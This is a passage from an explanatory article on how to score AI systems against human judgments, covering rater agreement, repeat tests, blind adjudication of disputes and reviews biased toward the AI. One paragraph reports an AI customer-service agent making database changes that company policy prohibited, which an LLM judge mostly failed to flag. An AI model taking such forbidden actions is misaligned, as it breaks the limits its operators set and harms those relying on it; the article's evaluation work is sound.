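Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected for this by resampling real raters along with all their ratings. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the correction raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 when the measure was matching the most common answer. On the chatbot conversations, the same measure needed 5,000 ratings. When noise affected 20% of the worse system's answers instead of 30%, even 50,000 ratings were not enough.

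Five people per case is therefore a compromise that only roughly separates clear cases from disputed ones. If 20% of qualified people would dissent on a case, a panel of five will be unanimous about 33% of the time. A panel of ten would be unanimous about 11% of the time, but would cost twice as much.

### Measure the humans first

Before scoring an AI against human labels, the evaluator should measure how well the humans agree. The calculation takes little work, but the result may mean starting again. Mao, whose two human raters had a kappa of only 0.17, recommends this check and also suggests using fewer categories, defined by conditions that a rater can check.

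Unclear definitions are a common problem. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used trained evaluators to record whether medical papers shared their data. Its audit of the "data sharing" labels corrected about a third of them, and the paper attributes the corrections more to differing definitions than to oversight. Rewriting a definition means collecting the verdicts again, so it makes sense to test the definitions on a small set of cases first. At 10 minutes per case, a panel of five would spend about 25 hours in total on 30 cases, compared with 333 hours on all 400.

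The panel should also decide some cases twice, preferably weeks apart and without knowing which cases are repeats. This shows how much of the disagreement comes from people contradicting themselves. Repeating 40 of the 400 cases would take the five people another 33 hours, and the wait would delay the results.

The AI should repeat cases too, which takes very little effort. Changing details that ought to make no difference also helps. JEV gave the same verdict on all 96 repeated requests that Li and colleagues sent, but it changed four of 48 verdicts when they reworded the instructions.

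Consistency doesn't show that an AI is right. Im had an LLM judge review 2,160 customer-service episodes twice. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. In 11 episodes, human annotators confirmed that the AI agent had made a database change that the company's policy prohibited. The LLM judge passed 10 or all 11, depending on how much information it had. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed data when it shouldn't have.

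### Report results by level of human agreement

The evaluator can now score the AI separately on cases where the humans agreed and cases where they didn't. Suppose the panel of five was unanimous on 200 of the 400 cases, split 4–1 on 120 and split 3–2 on 80. Each case has two possible verdicts, and two AI systems decide all 400 cases.

| Panel's vote | Cases | System X matches the majority | System Y matches the majority |
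|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 200 | 196 (98%) | 180 (90%) |
| 4–1 | 120 | 90 (75%) | 102 (85%) |
| 3–2 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 44 (55%) |
| All | 400 | 326 (81.5%) | 326 (81.5%) |

The systems have the same overall score, but X contradicts the unanimous panel four times and Y 20 times. The 95% confidence intervals for these contradiction rates are about 1% to 5% for X and 7% to 15% for Y, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Y's lead on the 3–2 cases is only four cases out of 80, which could easily be chance.

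This makes X look safer, but not necessarily more accurate. If each panel member is independently right 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, a 4–1 majority is right about 98% of the time, so nearly all of X's 30 departures from those majorities are errors too. X's expected accuracy would then be about 81.2% and Y's about 80.7%. Scoring the systems against one panel member at a time, which gives less weight to cases where people disagree, puts X ahead by 78.5% to 76.5%.

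The main reason to prefer X is that its mistakes are more likely to be ones that a qualified person would also make. That matters if a blatant error does more harm than a borderline one, or if users would stop trusting a system that gets obvious cases wrong. But if Y turns out to be right in the 20 cases where it contradicts the panel, the whole panel shares a mistake that Y avoids, and the evaluator should probably prefer Y.

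Producing this table takes a few minutes once the individual verdicts exist. Many published datasets contain only the majority label, which makes it impossible.

An overall agreement figure can hide a lot. In the chest X-ray results, AI matched radiologists best where radiologists disagreed with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, provides another example. It used an LLM judge to label what happened to the chatbot's original claim. The judge's kappa with a human was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two humans. Yet when both humans had chosen the same one of four labels, the judge chose that label only 44.9% of the time. Reducing the four labels to two, for whether the chatbot kept or dropped the claim, raised this to 85.2%.

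The judge seems able to tell whether a chatbot backed down, but not to make the finer distinctions. These figures are hard to reconcile fully, because a judge that so often misses the labels on which humans agree should have a lower kappa. The mismatch may be partly because the judge was compared with a human on 320 conversations, but humans were compared with each other on only 100.

The direction of the disagreements matters as well. The FDA discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone, and recommends publishing the full table of verdicts with two rates and their confidence intervals. Positive percent agreement is the share of the human's positive verdicts that the AI matches, and negative percent agreement is the same share for the human's negative verdicts.

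In the asylum example from the first section, two officers each granted 30 of 100 claims. If the first officer is the standard, the second has a positive percent agreement of 50% and a negative percent agreement of 79%. The AI that denies every claim has rates of 0% and 100%. Both agree with the first officer on 70% of claims, but reporting the two rates separately makes the difference between them clear.

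An AI may also decline to answer some cases, and leaving those out makes its score look better if they are the hard ones. For unclear test results, the FDA suggests calculating the score twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. An evaluator could likewise count an AI's refusals first as matches and then as mismatches. If an AI answers 80% of cases and agrees with humans on 90% of those, its agreement rate across all cases is between 72% and 92%.

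### Have people review the disputed cases blind

The last step is to find out who was right when the AI and the humans disagreed. People who weren't on the panel should review those cases without knowing which verdict is the AI's.

*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, sets a good example here. Two AI models labeled each claim, and a human settled their disagreements. The human saw the claim, the source material and the two labels in random order, without the models' names. The human could reject both labels, and did so in about one dispute in ten. Without that option, the human would have had to mark one model correct in each of those cases.

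Reviewers should also see some undisputed cases, so they don't assume every case contains an error. Li and colleagues included 20 as controls among the 183 items their reviewer checked.

A blind review of every dispute can show exactly how much more accurate one side is. Cases on which the AI and the human agree add equally to each side's accuracy, so only the disputes can separate them. If $q$ is the AI's accuracy and $h$ the human's, then:

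$$q - h = \frac{\text{disputes the AI won} - \text{disputes the human won}}{\text{all cases}}$$

The same formula can be used to compare two AIs. On 350 difficult questions from the JudgeBench benchmark, Li and colleagues' reviewer sided with GPT-6 in 57 disputes and with JEV in one, and was undecided in 11. GPT-6 was therefore correct on 56 more of the 350 questions, a difference of 16 percentage points.

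The formula can also save work. To choose between X and Y, the evaluator needs to review only the cases on which they gave different verdicts, regardless of the panel's verdicts. The table shows that there are between 32 and 148 of these. If three reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every such case, the review takes between 32 and 148 hours of reviewer time in total.

It doesn't show how accurate either system is. For that, reviewers must also check a sample of the cases where a system agrees with the panel's majority. X has 326 such cases, and checking a random 50 of them would take another 50 hours. If reviewers found no errors in those 50, the error rate among all 326 could still be as high as about 6%, which would lower X's accuracy by almost five points.

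The reviewers' findings should appear beside the original score, not replace it. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, a study of a test for two kinds of bacteria that cause pneumonia, retested only the disputed specimens and then revised the results. For one of the bacteria, the test's sensitivity rose from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports a more careful approach. In the 86 cases where the new test and the older one disagreed, a third test agreed with the new one in 55 and the older one in 31. The researchers published these numbers but left the original results unchanged, because they could not be sure the third test was right.

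### Reviews that favor the AI by design

Many reviews of disagreements are not blind, and some give the AI an advantage. In *Beyond human gold standards*, a reviewer reconsidered the human label whenever at least five language models agreed on a different answer, and could read the models' explanations. Mistakes that the models and humans shared therefore stayed in the reference standard.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two of the authors read language models' reasons for contradicting a benchmark's label and then reviewed those cases. If the two reviewers could not agree, the final label came from a vote among the original label, the two reviewers and the two models under test. When there are only two possible labels, any label that both models chose wins this vote, because one of the divided reviewers also chose it, giving it three of the five votes.

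UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* summarizes a study of virtual urgent care at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical center. The AI's recommendations matched the physician's in 56.8% of 461 visits. Reviewers rated the AI's advice better in 20.8% of visits and the physician's better in 11.3%.

But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the reviewers knew which advice came from the AI. K Health, which makes the AI, sponsored the study. The AI wasn't confident enough to give advice in 21% of cases. If the 56.8% agreement rate covers only visits where it gave advice, counting the others as mismatches would lower the rate to about 45%.

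### Who was right?

Reviews of disagreements do not always favor the AI. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, an expert reconsidered 85 ratings, out of 1,007 in total, on which a human and GPT-5-mini had differed in direction. The expert agreed with the human on 47 and with the AI on 38. By the formula above, the human was more accurate by less than one percentage point, a difference that could easily be chance. This review wasn't blind either, because the expert read both sides' reasons.

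Better evidence for AI comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect all the studies on a medical question and extract their data. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an AI system called otto-SR extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for humans. A later version of the paper explains that the reference standard came from blinded adjudication of the original reviews' data. The task also suits this kind of test because a reviewer can usually look up the right number in the study being reviewed.

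Blind review can also change which AI comes out ahead. On 240 questions about whether evidence supported an answer, JEV contradicted the benchmark's labels 30 times and GPT-6 did so 32 times. Li and colleagues' reviewer, who saw neither the labels nor the models' verdicts, found that the evidence did not support many of the labels, including 24 of the 26 that both models had contradicted. With the labels corrected, JEV had 10 errors and GPT-6 had 4.

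The largest set of disagreements comes from No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, which covers about 70,000 pieces of writing by students at 177 UK secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 decisions about which of two pieces was better, and the AI agreed with 83% of them, about as often as teachers agree with each other. The AI's decisions also place every piece on a scale from about 300 to 700, and the gap between two pieces shows how serious a disagreement about them is. Half of the 22,913 disagreements were over pieces no more than 15 points apart, and only 324 were over pieces more than 80 points apart.

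*Can you find the AI howler?* explains that No More Marking reviewed the big disagreements between the AI and humans itself and asked schools to do the same. The company says that all of the really big ones so far have been human errors. In the largest, the better piece was in handwriting that was hard to read, and the AI had transcribed it accurately. An earlier method, in which the AI gave each piece a mark instead of comparing two, had produced some baffling errors.

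A tired teacher quite plausibly does click on the wrong piece sometimes, but the company sells this AI marking and advertises it with the agreement rate, and neither account mentions blinding. The comparison is also uneven. Each human verdict is a single decision made in about half a minute, whereas the AI's position comes from a scale that combines thousands of its decisions. This averaging hides most of the AI's occasional slips but none of the teacher's. The 324 largest disagreements are also only 1.4% of the total, so they are little evidence of who was right in the rest.

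Other research on marking is less encouraging. The University of Cambridge reports that AI systems tended to undervalue the university essays that humans ranked highest and overvalue those ranked lowest. The systems also gave higher marks for length, vocabulary and complex sentences, which often have little to do with academic quality. Such a bias might produce only small disagreements, so a review of only the largest ones could miss it.

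No More Marking could settle much of this with little work. Three teachers who did not know the earlier verdicts could judge each of the 324 pairs again. At 30 seconds per decision, this would take them about eight hours combined. Judging a random sample of 1,000 of the smaller disagreements in the same way would take another 25 hours.
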